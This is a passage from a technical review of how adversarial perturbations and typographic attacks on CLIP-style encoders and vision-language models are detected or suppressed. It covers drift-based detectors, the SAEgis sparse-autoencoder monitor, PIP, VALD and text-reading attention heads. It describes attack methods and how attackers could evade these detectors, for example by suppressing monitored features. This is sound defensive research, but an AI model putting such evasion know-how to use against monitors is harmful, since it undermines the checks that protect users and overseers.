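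A 5% false positive rate is high for routine use. If one image in a thousand were an attack, the full detector would raise about 54 false alarms for every attack it caught. The results above are also only for attacks that don't take the detector into account, and an attacker who knows about it does considerably better.

A more direct approach is to train the captions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, replaced the words before "Clean" and "Adversarial" with trainable vectors and added a small trainable network after CLIP's image encoder. They trained on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 attacked ones, and reached about 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy on eight attacks. A version trained only on FGSM also did well on most of the other attacks, but its accuracy fell to 94.5% on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a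 person's identity. Its macro-F1, which gives clean and attacked images equal weight, fell further, to 84.4%, because it misclassified many images in the smaller class. These results come only from face portraits, which vary much less than the images people send to a chatbot.

### False stability

Stability deserves a closer look, because researchers have disagreed about which way it goes. One might expect attacked images to be fragile, since the perturbation depends on exact pixel values. But Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that under a little random noise, attacked images move *less* in embedding space than clean ones. They call this "false stability". Their measure is the drift ratio,

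τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the embedding of image x and n is random noise. If the embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.15. Xing and colleagues averaged this ratio over 100 clean images and 100 PGD-attacked ones from each of 16 datasets. The attacked images had unusually low ratios when the noise was small (1/255 or 4/255), and their ratios rose steeply when it was larger.

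The team uses this in a defence that adds noise of up to 4/255 to an image. If the ratio is below 0.2, the defence treats the image as attacked and computes a second perturbation that pushes the embedding away from where the attacker put it. A developer can choose the threshold using only clean images.

Across the 16 datasets, the defence raised CLIP's average accuracy on attacked images from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. These figures describe the whole defence, so they don't give the recall or false positive rate of the 0.2 rule. Results at other thresholds do show a trade-off between accuracy on attacked images and accuracy on clean ones. At 0.1, accuracy on attacked images was only 18.1%. At 0.4 it was 44.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 47.8%, presumably because the defence was applying its correction to many images that nobody had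 attacked.

The best threshold also seems to depend on the type of image. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the defence and random noise alone both gave 81.18% accuracy, so the rule can hardly ever have fired. On clean ImageNet photos, accuracy was about 10 points lower with the defence than with random noise alone, so the rule must have fired often. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 28.8% to 50.1%, but added only about 2 points on attacked ImageNet photos. A single threshold would therefore be a poor choice for a service that receives many kinds of image.

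Xing and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why random noise barely moves the embedding of an attacked image. Adding small noise n to an image moves its embedding by about ‖Jn‖, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of each embedding coordinate to each pixel value. PGD moves an image in the direction that changes the model's answer fastest. Random noise spreads over all directions, so it has only a tiny component in that one.

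I don't think this argument works as it stands, because random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, for clean images as well as attacked ones. For independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the expected squared movement is

E‖Jn‖² = (ε²/3) Σ Jᵢⱼ²

False stability therefore requires the overall sensitivity, the sum of the squared entries of J, to be lower at the attacked image. That doesn't follow from the argument, though the measurements may still be right.

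### More noise reverses the effect

According to Xing and colleagues, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2021) found the opposite, that attacked images are *more* vulnerable to small noise than clean ones. The size of the noise could explain at least part of the disagreement.

*Beyond False Stability* measures drift over a wide range of noise levels. Attacked images move slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. The same reversal appears with uniform and Gaussian noise, on two versions of CLIP, and for attacks limited to 1/255, 4/255 or 8/255. Strong changes in colour or geometry also move attacked images further than clean ones.

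An attacked embedding may barely move under weak noise but shift abruptly under strong noise, while a clean embedding moves more predictably at any noise level. There is direct evidence for the effect of strong noise on attacked images. Adding noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked images from almost zero to 60.5%. The noise largely destroyed the perturbation but left the subject of the photo recognisable.

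Strong noise also makes a better detector. *Beyond False Stability* adds noise of up to 24/255 and flags images that move *more* than 0.85, measured as a plain distance rather than a ratio. This rule flags fewer than 10% of clean images, compared with more than 25% for Xing and colleagues' rule on the same eight datasets. Using it to trigger their defence raised accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy on attacked images almost unchanged, at 69.6%. Applying the defence to every image gives 70.9% on attacked images, so the new rule must catch nearly all the attacks that the defence can repair.

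Noise size can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues' claim was also about small noise. The type of attack may also matter. Xing and colleagues studied attacks that take many steps to make the model's answer as wrong as possible, which may push an image far into the wrong label's region. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would leave the image near the boundary, where even a little noise might change the label back.

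"CW" refers to different attacks in different papers. Krakover and colleagues used the original version, which looks for the smallest change that works. The drift experiments used versions with a fixed pixel limit, which can keep changing the image after the attack has succeeded. Both drift-based defences work about as well against these versions as against PGD, but how drift behaves under the smallest possible attacks is still an open question.

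This signal also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues' defence was for networks hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). *Beyond False Stability* finds that in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked images drift by nearly the same amount at every noise level, so a developer who hardens the encoder this way loses the signal.

This may help explain why Vashagh and Razavi-Far's stability measurements work so well. Their network learns from examples whether a large or a small change is suspicious, so nobody has to decide in advance. But what it learns may hold only for the attacks and image types in its training data.

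### Attacks or just noise?

Real images are rarely as clean as benchmark images. Phone photos taken at night are grainy, messaging apps compress pictures, and people upload blurry scans. A detector that flags all of these is a poor attack detector, even if it perfectly separates clean and attacked benchmark photos. The problem is not specific to CLIP. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) points out that almost all the detection methods it reviews only separate attacked images from unattacked ones, and tries to distinguish deliberate from accidental noise.

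Krakover and colleagues, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, Xing and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their methods flag clean images that are compressed, blurred or naturally noisy. Zhang and colleagues blur some images during training, which might teach their detector to tolerate blur, but they don't test whether it does. *Beyond False Stability* adds noise to clean images to measure drift, but it doesn't measure how a photo that was already noisy would score.

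The concern is greatest for A4D. Several of its captions describe a noisy or damaged image, it works best on the attacks that look most like noise, and a plain noise estimator matches it on some of those attacks. A grainy photo would very likely get a high score.

Evidence from other detectors is mixed. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that its detector, which works on a different principle, reaches 96.43% accuracy and an AUC of 99% on images with ordinary Gaussian noise. The benchmark also includes blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, but these figures are for Gaussian noise only.

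JPEG compression may be the harder case. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied six deepfake detectors built on the same CLIP encoder. They smoothed each image with a small median filter and measured how much the deepfake detector's output changed, expecting attacked images to change more. For one of the six, this separated attacked images from clean ones with AUCs of 81% to 98%. But the signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70, a fairly ordinary setting for web images, which could mean missed attacks, false alarms or both. The response profile may have the same problem, since it also relies heavily on the effects of small changes to an image.

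The best evidence that the response profile detects more than noise comes from Flow, an attack that bends the image without adding noise. A detector trained only on PGD still separated Flow images from clean ones with AUCs of 90% to 97%. Both attacks drive CLIP toward a wrong label, and the profile may reflect that effect. Compressed photos could still cause false alarms if compression disturbs the same measurements for a different reason.

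FGSM moves each pixel value in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. As a simple control, an experimenter could change the same pixels by the same amount in random directions, producing an equally noisy image without an attack. If a detector flagged both kinds of image equally often, it would be detecting noise rather than the attack.

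## Do individual features in the encoder's layers respond to perturbations?

GeoDetect and the caption-based detectors mostly work from the encoder's final output, but particular features in earlier layers may carry clearer traces of the noise. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives one reason to look inside the encoder. Even when an attacker optimises an image against the whole model, the visual features contain the harmful signal before they reach the language model.

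SAEgis, a detector from May 2026, looks for such features in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small version of Alibaba's open VLM. It reads the first and eleventh layers of the vision encoder and the output of the projection layer.

### From activations to a count

A single number in a layer's output often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the output as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. For one image token with activation vector h, it computes

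f = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = W′f + b′

where f is the list of features and ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h from them. The function σ sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and W′ and the two offsets b and b′ to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. With so few active features per token, each feature tends to represent one recurring pattern, such as fur or a printed letter. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, studied this effect in CLIP-style encoders.

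Training the SAE takes no attacked images, but finding the features that respond to attacks does. SAEgis scores each feature on each image:

score = (peak activation) × ln(1 + number of tokens where the feature is active)

A feature that peaks at 3 and is active on 20 tokens scores 3 × ln 21, or about 9.1. If it is active on 200 tokens, it scores about 15.9. Doubling the peak to 6 on 20 tokens raises the score to 18.3, more than the tenfold increase in tokens does, so the score depends more on strength than on spread. Including spread still makes sense because a perturbation usually covers the whole image.

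SAEgis then keeps the 256 features most associated with attacks. For a new image, it counts how many of them are active, averaged over the image tokens, and flags the image if the count is above a threshold. The threshold is the value at which SAEgis flags 2% of a separate set of clean images.

An SAE's reconstruction error failed to separate clean images from attacked ones. Using this error for detection is simpler and needs no attack examples. The idea is that an SAE trained to reconstruct ordinary activations might reconstruct attacked ones less accurately. One possible explanation for the failure is that a perturbation activates patterns the SAE can already represent, but in an unusual number or combination.

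### The two baselines

The developers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. The first, which they call the dense baseline, uses the raw activations of the same layers, without an SAE. This comparison is the more informative of the two because it shows what the SAE contributes.

The second is *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a hidden-state monitor. It prompts the VLM with an irrelevant yes/no question about the image, such as "Is there a clock?" It discards the answer but records the attention from its first word to each image token, keeping the strongest value for each layer and token. The main test model, InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 32 image tokens and 32 language-model layers, which gives 1,024 values. A linear classifier uses these values to predict whether the image has been attacked.

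Zhang and colleagues trained this classifier on 5,000 clean COCO photos and 5,000 attacked versions, made with PGD at a limit of 8/255. On new photos with the same attack, it had a recall of 96.5% and flagged about 1% of clean images. A decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacks but flagged 15% of clean images. For fainter perturbations, the full classifier's recall fell to 83% at a limit of 4/255 and 38% at 2/255.

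In one test on attacks against the vision encoder, PIP flagged 10% of clean COCO photos. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack being different from the one in training, but that can't explain errors on clean images, which contain no attack. In both the PGD and C&W tests, the same classifier flagged about 1% of clean COCO photos and 10% of clean ImageNet photos, which suggests that the type of image is responsible. The COCO results in the encoder-attack test are also identical in every column to those in the matching ImageNet test, so a copying error is possible.

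### Familiar images, unfamiliar images, unfamiliar attacks

The SAEgis experiments use three sets of images: NIPS17, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks; images from the LLaVA project; and medical images. The three attacks used, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, are transfer attacks, meaning that the attacker computes the perturbation on other models and hopes it also fools the target. Each test has 100 clean and 100 attacked images.

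The main measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags every image has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. An F1 in the sixties is therefore not evidence that a detector can distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

The table gives the average F1 in percent. SAEgis and the dense baseline each combine three layers.

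| Detector | Same image type and attack | New image type | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | 97.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| Dense baseline | 98.0 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 89.3 |

The SAE adds nothing on familiar images, where the dense baseline does slightly better than SAEgis. The baseline is also slightly better on new attacks. SAEgis has a clear advantage only when the type of image changes.

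Precision and recall show where this advantage comes from. Because there were 100 images of each kind, they also give the number of clean images each detector flagged. The next table lists recall, then the false positive rate, both averaged over the three attacks.

| Developed on → tested on | SAEgis | Dense baseline | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | 92%, 1% | 100%, 7% | 87%, 2% |
| LLaVA → medical | 94%, 6% | 100%, 53% | 86%, 2% |
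| Medical → NIPS17 | 100%, 15% | 100%, 58% | 72%, 2% |
| Medical → LLaVA | 99%, 9% | 100%, 72% | 37%, 2% |

The dense baseline catches nearly every attack, but in three of the four cases it also flags more than half of the clean images. Going from medical images to LLaVA images, it flags at least 95 of 100 clean images for two of the three attacks, so it barely distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. SAEgis does far better, although its false positive rate averages about 8% across all these tests, four times the intended 2%. But going from NIPS17 to medical images, the dense baseline has the higher F1 on M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and the two methods are nearly tied on SSA-CWA.

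PIP flagged exactly two of 100 clean images in all 27 tests, including those on new attacks. A threshold carried over from X-rays to holiday photos would be unlikely to give the same false positive rate every time, so the developers probably set PIP's threshold on clean images from each test set. That would have given PIP an advantage over the other two detectors, but it still missed most attacks on LLaVA images after training on medical images.

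The choice of threshold also matters for the dense baseline, which may have ranked attacked images above clean ones well but had the wrong threshold for the new image type. If so, a developer could fix it with a hundred or so clean images of that type, and much of SAEgis's advantage would disappear. F1 at a single threshold can't distinguish poor ranking from a poorly chosen threshold, but AUC could.

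### Is the SAE necessary?

Sparse features might transfer better because choosing only 256 of them discards most of the information about the subject of the picture. Raw activations mix that information with information about the perturbation, so a detector developed on X-rays may partly learn what X-rays look like. When the developers chose features separately on each of the three image sets, a substantial share of the 256 were the same in all three, even though the medical images look very different from the others. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Tseng, 2025) also reports that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images.

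Research on language models is less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) finds that classifiers built on SAE features do worse than ordinary ones built on raw activations when training data is plentiful and balanced. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) highlights that, in the same study, SAE features looked better when the classifier could combine them across many tokens, but the gap shrank once the ordinary classifier could do the same. SAEgis also combines information across tokens, so the strength of its dense baseline matters a lot.

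The language-model results on unfamiliar data are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests whether SAE features can detect if a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best features are about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear classifier on raw activations. A few features match the linear classifier on some new datasets, but performance varies a lot between datasets.

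An SAE can still have practical benefits. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses detectors to track the topic of a language model's text. They were about as accurate without an SAE, but on a 4-billion-parameter model they needed 7.6 to 20.7 million parameters, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 million with an SAE. SAEgis can also work with very few attack examples, reaching an F1 of around 80% in one test on a new image type with ten attacked images and 800 clean ones. That is well below the full result but clearly better than flagging every image.

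### The first layer transfers best

The three layers differ most when the features are tested on an attack that wasn't used to choose them. When features were chosen on SSA-CWA and tested on M-Attack, recall on NIPS17 images was 91% at the encoder's first layer and 35% at the projection layer. On LLaVA images, it was 98% and 58%. On medical images, recall fell steadily with depth, from 83% at the first layer to 56% at the eleventh and 30% at the projection layer.

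The dense baseline has the same weakness. It detected only 4% of M-Attack images on NIPS17 when it used a single layer, but all of them when it used three.

SAEgis suggests that attacks share low-level traces, such as fine texture and edges, but shift the image's overall meaning in different ways. The features it selects are consistent with this. At the first layer, many of the 256 features are the same for all three attacks. Deeper in the model, the features for SSA-CWA diverge from those for the other two, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack still share most of theirs.

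That overlap also makes the test on new attacks easier than it sounds. The developers chose features on SSA-CWA and tested them on M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which are similar in design and produce similar perturbations, so the test covers little more than one new kind of attack. A really different attack could give a different result.

Work on making CLIP more robust independently suggests that the early layers are important. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary CLIP and replaced its parts one by one, beginning at the input, with parts from a version trained on attacked images. Ordinary CLIP got 0% of attacked images right. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention step of the first layer raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

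Nie and colleagues also found that the new patch layer suppressed fine detail, much as a slight blur would. The first attention step now produced nearly the same output whatever the image. Its output for a random picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white square, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. A model can therefore stop most of the perturbation in its first steps, so the perturbation must depend heavily on what those steps let through.

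*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by filtering images. As the filter removes finer detail, the CLIP embeddings of attacked images change abruptly, which suggests that the attacks rely on medium and fine detail. Grain and compression also alter fine detail, so attacks are probably hardest to distinguish from ordinary noise at the layer that transfers best.

The later layers are still useful in combination. On medical images, the eleventh layer caught 56 of 100 M-Attack images and the projection layer caught 30. Together they caught 88, so at least two were images that neither layer had caught alone. Weak evidence from two layers can apparently be enough to detect an attack when combined. But adding the eleventh layer to the first lowered recall from 83% to 79%, and recall rose to 90% only when the projection layer was added as well.

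A detector can also get a strong signal from the encoder's output by comparing an image's embedding with those of altered copies. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten copies using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. If the average similarity between their embeddings and the original's is high enough, the system treats the image as clean. Otherwise, the VLM describes the original and all the copies, and a second check looks for disagreement between the descriptions. Setting the thresholds requires no examples of attacks.

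VALD caught 95.5% of M-Attack images on Qwen3-VL-4B and 99.5% on LLaVA-1.5, while flagging 7% and 4% of clean images. VALD flags an image only if it fails both checks, so the embedding check alone must have caught at least as many attacks. This fits the earlier finding that strong changes move attacked images further than clean ones. SAEgis may therefore have low recall at the projection layer because features chosen for one attack are the wrong ones for another, rather than because the signal is lost by that layer.

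VALD's effectiveness depends on which alterations it applies to the image. M-Attack crops the image repeatedly while computing the perturbation, so its perturbations survive cropping. When VALD used only crops, its descriptions of M-Attack images were no closer to the correct captions than the unprotected model's. Using only blur restored nearly all of the lost quality.

Other threats may show up in other layers. *DetectViT* (2026) compares the attention patterns within each layer to detect backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model so that a particular trigger in the image changes its output. Its signal tends to peak in the deeper layers, so a developer who monitored only the first layer might detect perturbations well but miss backdoors.

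### When the count goes wrong

SAEgis examines three tests in which the projection layer did badly. In the first, SAEgis chose features using LLaVA images attacked with SSA-CWA and was tested on medical images. Clean medical images activated more of the chosen features than clean LLaVA images did, so the threshold was too low and SAEgis flagged 41 of 100 clean images.

The second test also went from LLaVA to medical images, but with M-Attack. This time the counts for medical images were lower than expected, so the threshold was too high and SAEgis missed 34 of 100 attacks. The same change of image type shifted the counts in opposite directions in the two tests, probably because the two attacks led to different sets of 256 features. A developer therefore can't correct for medical images once and reuse the correction after choosing new features.

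Both problems look fixable with a new threshold based on clean medical images. The third is worse because no threshold would have separated clean and attacked images well. In that case, the images came from NIPS17, and the features were chosen on SSA-CWA and tested on M-Attack. The clean images had about the right counts, but the attacked images had similar ones, and SAEgis missed 65 of 100 attacks.

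Combining the three layers reduced false alarms from 41 to 13 in the first case, and missed attacks from 34 to 9 in the second and from 65 to 1 in the third.

Only some of these differences are large enough to trust despite the small test sets. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for several results on 100 images.

| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, first layer, M-Attack on NIPS17 | 91% | 84–95% |
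| Recall, projection layer, same test | 35% | 26–45% |
| Recall when every attack is caught | 100% | 96–100% |
| False positive rate with two false alarms | 2% | 0.6–7% |

The gap between the first layer and the projection layer is clearly real, but the gap between 97.3% and 98.0% on familiar images could easily be due to chance. Although each figure is an average of nine tests, the tests probably reuse the same clean images.

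The uncertainty matters most for the false positive rate. For a service that receives a million clean images a day, that last interval corresponds to between 6,000 and 70,000 daily false alarms. Narrowing it would take thousands of clean images, but these are much easier to collect than attacks, so the improvement would take little effort.

### Robots, other models and prepared attackers

There appears to be no independent replication of SAEgis as of December 2026. The closest related result comes from robotics. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their attacker uses an adversarial patch, a visible pattern optimised to make the robot move wrongly. (Aoki also discussed SAEgis with its developers, so the two projects are not entirely separate.)

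The team trained an SAE on clean runs, then switched the patch on and off during a task. The activations of several features rose and fell with the patch in multiple runs. This is fairly direct evidence that individual features can respond to an attack, because little else about the task changed.

For detection, however, Horiba and colleagues used an ordinary linear classifier on raw activations from the fifth layer of the language model. It caught 82% to 85% of patch appearances and flagged less than 1% of clean moments. When the classifier flagged a patch, the system weakened the SAE feature. With ten patch appearances per run, this raised one robot model's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below its 54.4% without an attack. Weakening the feature all the time cut the success rate without an attack to 35.2%. The feature evidently also does something useful in normal operation,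 so its activity alone doesn't prove an attack.

Horiba and colleagues made only one patch for each robot model and left unseen attacks to future work, so their classifier may have learned to recognise one particular patch. SAEgis has faced a harder test of generalisation to other attacks, but only on perturbations and in one VLM. Typographic attacks add no fine noise, so they need separate evidence, although other researchers have reduced their effect by suppressing SAE features in CLIP.

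A different encoder would need new SAEs and a new choice of features. The part of SAEgis that reads the first layer might carry over to other models in the Qwen2.5-VL family, because they share an encoder.

Attackers who know about the 256 features could also try to suppress them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows something similar in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Four of the eight most active features were related to biology, and a search for a small change that would suppress them removed all four from the top eight. Only three of the original eight remained. The main SAEgis experiments don't include an attacker who tries to suppress the 256 features.

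## What do encoders know about text in an image, and can that flag a typographic attack?

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues discovered typographic attacks in 2021. When someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, CLIP tends to classify the object as whatever the label names. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that Goh and colleagues described this as "reading first, looking later".

A word in an image can mislead CLIP only if the encoder represents it, and researchers have now located much of this representation. They have mostly used this knowledge to stop text from affecting the encoder's output, but detecting a typographic attack is a harder problem.

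### The test images

Most of this research uses the same few collections of real photos, in which the attack is usually a word on a sticky note.

| Benchmark | Photos | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

Adding the text digitally takes less work. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) did this for an earlier benchmark, TypoD, and varied properties such as the word's position. All four open VLMs it tested were vulnerable, though the stronger ones were less so.

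Digital text seems to be a reasonable substitute for handwriting, though it is a harsher test. Westerhoff and colleagues made a second version of SCAM by digitally adding the same words to the covered notes. The average accuracy of the 99 CLIP-style models fell by 36 percentage points, compared with 26 for the handwritten notes. Larger notes also did more damage. Accuracy also depended heavily on training data, with versions of one encoder design ranging from 68% to 92% on the handwritten attacks.

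### Where the word appears

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced written words through five sizes of CLIP. They printed the name of a wrong class at a random position on each photo in ImageNet-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes. A photo of a cat, for example, might include the word "banana".

They then trained linear probes on the CLS token, the vector that summarises the whole image. A linear probe is a very simple classifier, which computes

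ŷ = wᵀh + b

where h is the CLS token at some layer, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. One probe had to name the object and another had to name the printed word.

The word probe was more than 99% accurate at the final layer of all five models. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer, but the word probe did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly in the second half of the network. SAEgis found almost the reverse for perturbations, where the features that transferred best to new attacks were in the first layer. A monitor that read only the first layer would probably miss typographic attacks.

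The probes also suggest that the attention steps bring in information about the word, since accuracy tended to rise after each attention step and fall after the small network that follows it. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for the source among the attention heads. Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel, and each head draws information from its own selection of vectors.

### Finding the heads that read

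A head assigns a weight to every patch and to the CLS token itself, and the weights add up to 1. The typographic attention score measures how much of the weight on patches goes to patches that contain text:

T = average over images of ( Σ aₜ over text patches / Σ aₜ over all patches )

Here aₜ is the attention weight from the CLS token to patch t. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the CLS token, 0.3 on text patches and 0.1 on other patches, its score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

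To calculate the scores, the team added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photos that had little or no writing. In an encoder with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14. Most heads in the smallest model showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy started to climb only after the layers that contain them.

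*Dyslexify* tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, because a high score doesn't prove that a head does harm. It sets the head's contribution to the CLS token to zero and leaves the patch vectors alone. If this improves accuracy on the photos with added text, the head stays switched off; otherwise it is turned back on. The search ends when accuracy on clean photos would fall by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in each of the others.

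In a more direct causal test, Hufe and colleagues fixed the weight that a selected head gives to the CLS token at a chosen value, α, and rescaled the patch weights to add up to 1 − α. For example, if a head gives 0.4 to the CLS token and 0.15 and 0.45 to two patches, setting α to 0.6 reduces the patch weights to 0.10 and 0.30. Raising α weakened the attack and lowering α strengthened it. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry the word into the CLS token, since changing α wouldn't have this effect if the heads merely happened to attend to text.

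### What suppression gains and loses

On ImageNet-100 with added text, switching off the heads raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.06 points, depending on the model. The largest gain was from 46.70% to 68.76%. On clean ImageNet-100 photos, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 points, and the smallest model improved slightly. Losses elsewhere were a little larger, reaching 1.74 points for one model on aircraft photos.

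The gains carried over to real sticky notes, where they ranged from about 9 to 31 points, and to a medical task. Misleading text on photos of skin lesions reduced a CLIP-based melanoma classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and suppression raised it to 81.4%.

The main drawback is that the encoder gets much worse at reading. In one test, the second-smallest model's accuracy at matching a picture of a word to the correct entry in a short list fell from about 66% to 35.5%. This loss hardly matters for a skin-lesion classifier, but it would badly damage a chatbot that reads receipts. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a more flexible option, an encoder that takes a written instruction to read or ignore the text in an image.

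### Other ways to find text features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed individual features instead of whole heads. They trained an SAE on the last layer of a small CLIP model and compared the SAE's features on ImageNet-100 photos with and without added text. They selected features that were much more active when text was present, then added others that pointed in similar directions. The defence sets the resulting 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero.

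The gains were modest on RTA-100 and PAINT but larger on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 54% to 79%. An older defence, which adds a trained token to CLIP's text prompts, reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%. The SAE method lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, showed that finding the heads requires no training at all. Their method draws random directions in each head's output space, 16 for every dimension. For each direction it asks how much the head's output in that direction would grow if the head paid slightly more attention to patch j:

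attribution = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

Aⱼ is the current attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average over all patches. With Aⱼ = 0.2, Vⱼ = 5 and F = 1, the attribution is 0.2 × (5 − 1), or 0.8. The method separately averages the positive attributions over text patches and over other patches. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the text score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. Heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer count as text heads.

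This improves on *Dyslexify*'s score because a head can attend to a patch without drawing much information from it. The search is also much faster. It uses 1,280 images with text added at known positions and takes between 7.5 and 46 seconds per model on one A100 GPU. *Dyslexify*'s full search took about an hour for the smallest model and more than six hours for two larger ones, on a newer GPU, though *Dyslexify* also reports that far fewer images gave nearly the same result.

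The same team published a different approach in November. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a relative of the SAE that learns separate features for each head. They then collected the images that most strongly activate each feature and measured how similar those images are to one another:

clarity = average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images

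Clarity measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. It is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats and low for a lettering feature, which may respond to a camera, a book cover and a perfume bottle that have little in common except the writing. The method suppresses heads whose features have unusually low average clarity. It needs neither class labels nor images with added text, but it requires training the features first.

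The table compares the methods on photos with sticky notes. The SAE results are for one small encoder, and the others are averages over five sizes of CLIP.

| Method | RTA-100, before → after | PAINT, before → after | Loss on clean photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 66% → 72% | 63% → 67% | 0.7 points |
| *Dyslexify* | 55.0% → 68.5% | 54.4% → 72.2% | 0.2 points |
| Random directions | 55.1% → 71.7% | 54.8% → 74.7% | under 1 point |
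| Clarity | 55.1% → 69.9% | 55.1% → 70.9% | 1.0 point |

The differences between the last three are fairly small. The November paper's largest gain, 46.9 points, isn't directly comparable with *Dyslexify*'s 22.06 because the two figures come from different tests. The 46.9 points (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 54.4) are for one model on Disentangling, which has few photos and only eight attack words. *Dyslexify* gained 26.7 points with a model of the same size on its version of that benchmark.

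Clarity also lowered the largest model's score on clean photos by 3.3 points, more than three times the drop that *Dyslexify* allows. Still, a control experiment suggests that it finds the right heads. Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 equally sized random sets of heads in each model. Suppressing the heads Clarity chose worked better than suppressing the best random set in every model, although the margin for the largest was only 0.2 points.

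### Suppression does much less for VLMs

*Dyslexify* protects only the CLS token, so the word written in the image can still reach LLaVA's language model through the patch vectors. For VLMs, Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' output to zero for every patch.

In the July tests, suppressing the selected heads raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's average accuracy on questions about attacked images from 70.1% to 71.7%. Gemma 3 improved by a similar amount, and InternVL3.5 hardly changed. In the November follow-up, suppressing random heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, and suppressing the selected heads worked better only on the hard ones.

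One possible reason is that patch vectors carry the text through many routes, and a few heads in the last layers control only some of those routes.

### Text is not an attack

All these methods look for text, which is right for a classifier of everyday objects because it rarely needs to read. But a detector that blocked every image with text would make a VLM much less useful, since most such images are harmless. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) makes this point about any system that screens incoming images, and cites an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, a large web dataset, contain text.

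Suppose half the images a service receives contain writing and one in a thousand is a typographic attack. A perfect text detector would catch every attack but raise about 500 false alarms per attack.

*Dyslexify* comes closest to measuring a detection rate. In the smallest model, the head with the highest typographic score attends mostly to the CLS token when an image has no text, and shifts its attention to the patches when there is text. Hufe and colleagues used the amount of attention on the patches to separate ImageNet-100 photos with added text from the originals, and got an AUC of 88.7%. Many of the originals that scored high contained watermarks or copyright notices. The head had correctly responded to text in these photos, but an alarm based on it would have wrongly flagged them as attacks.

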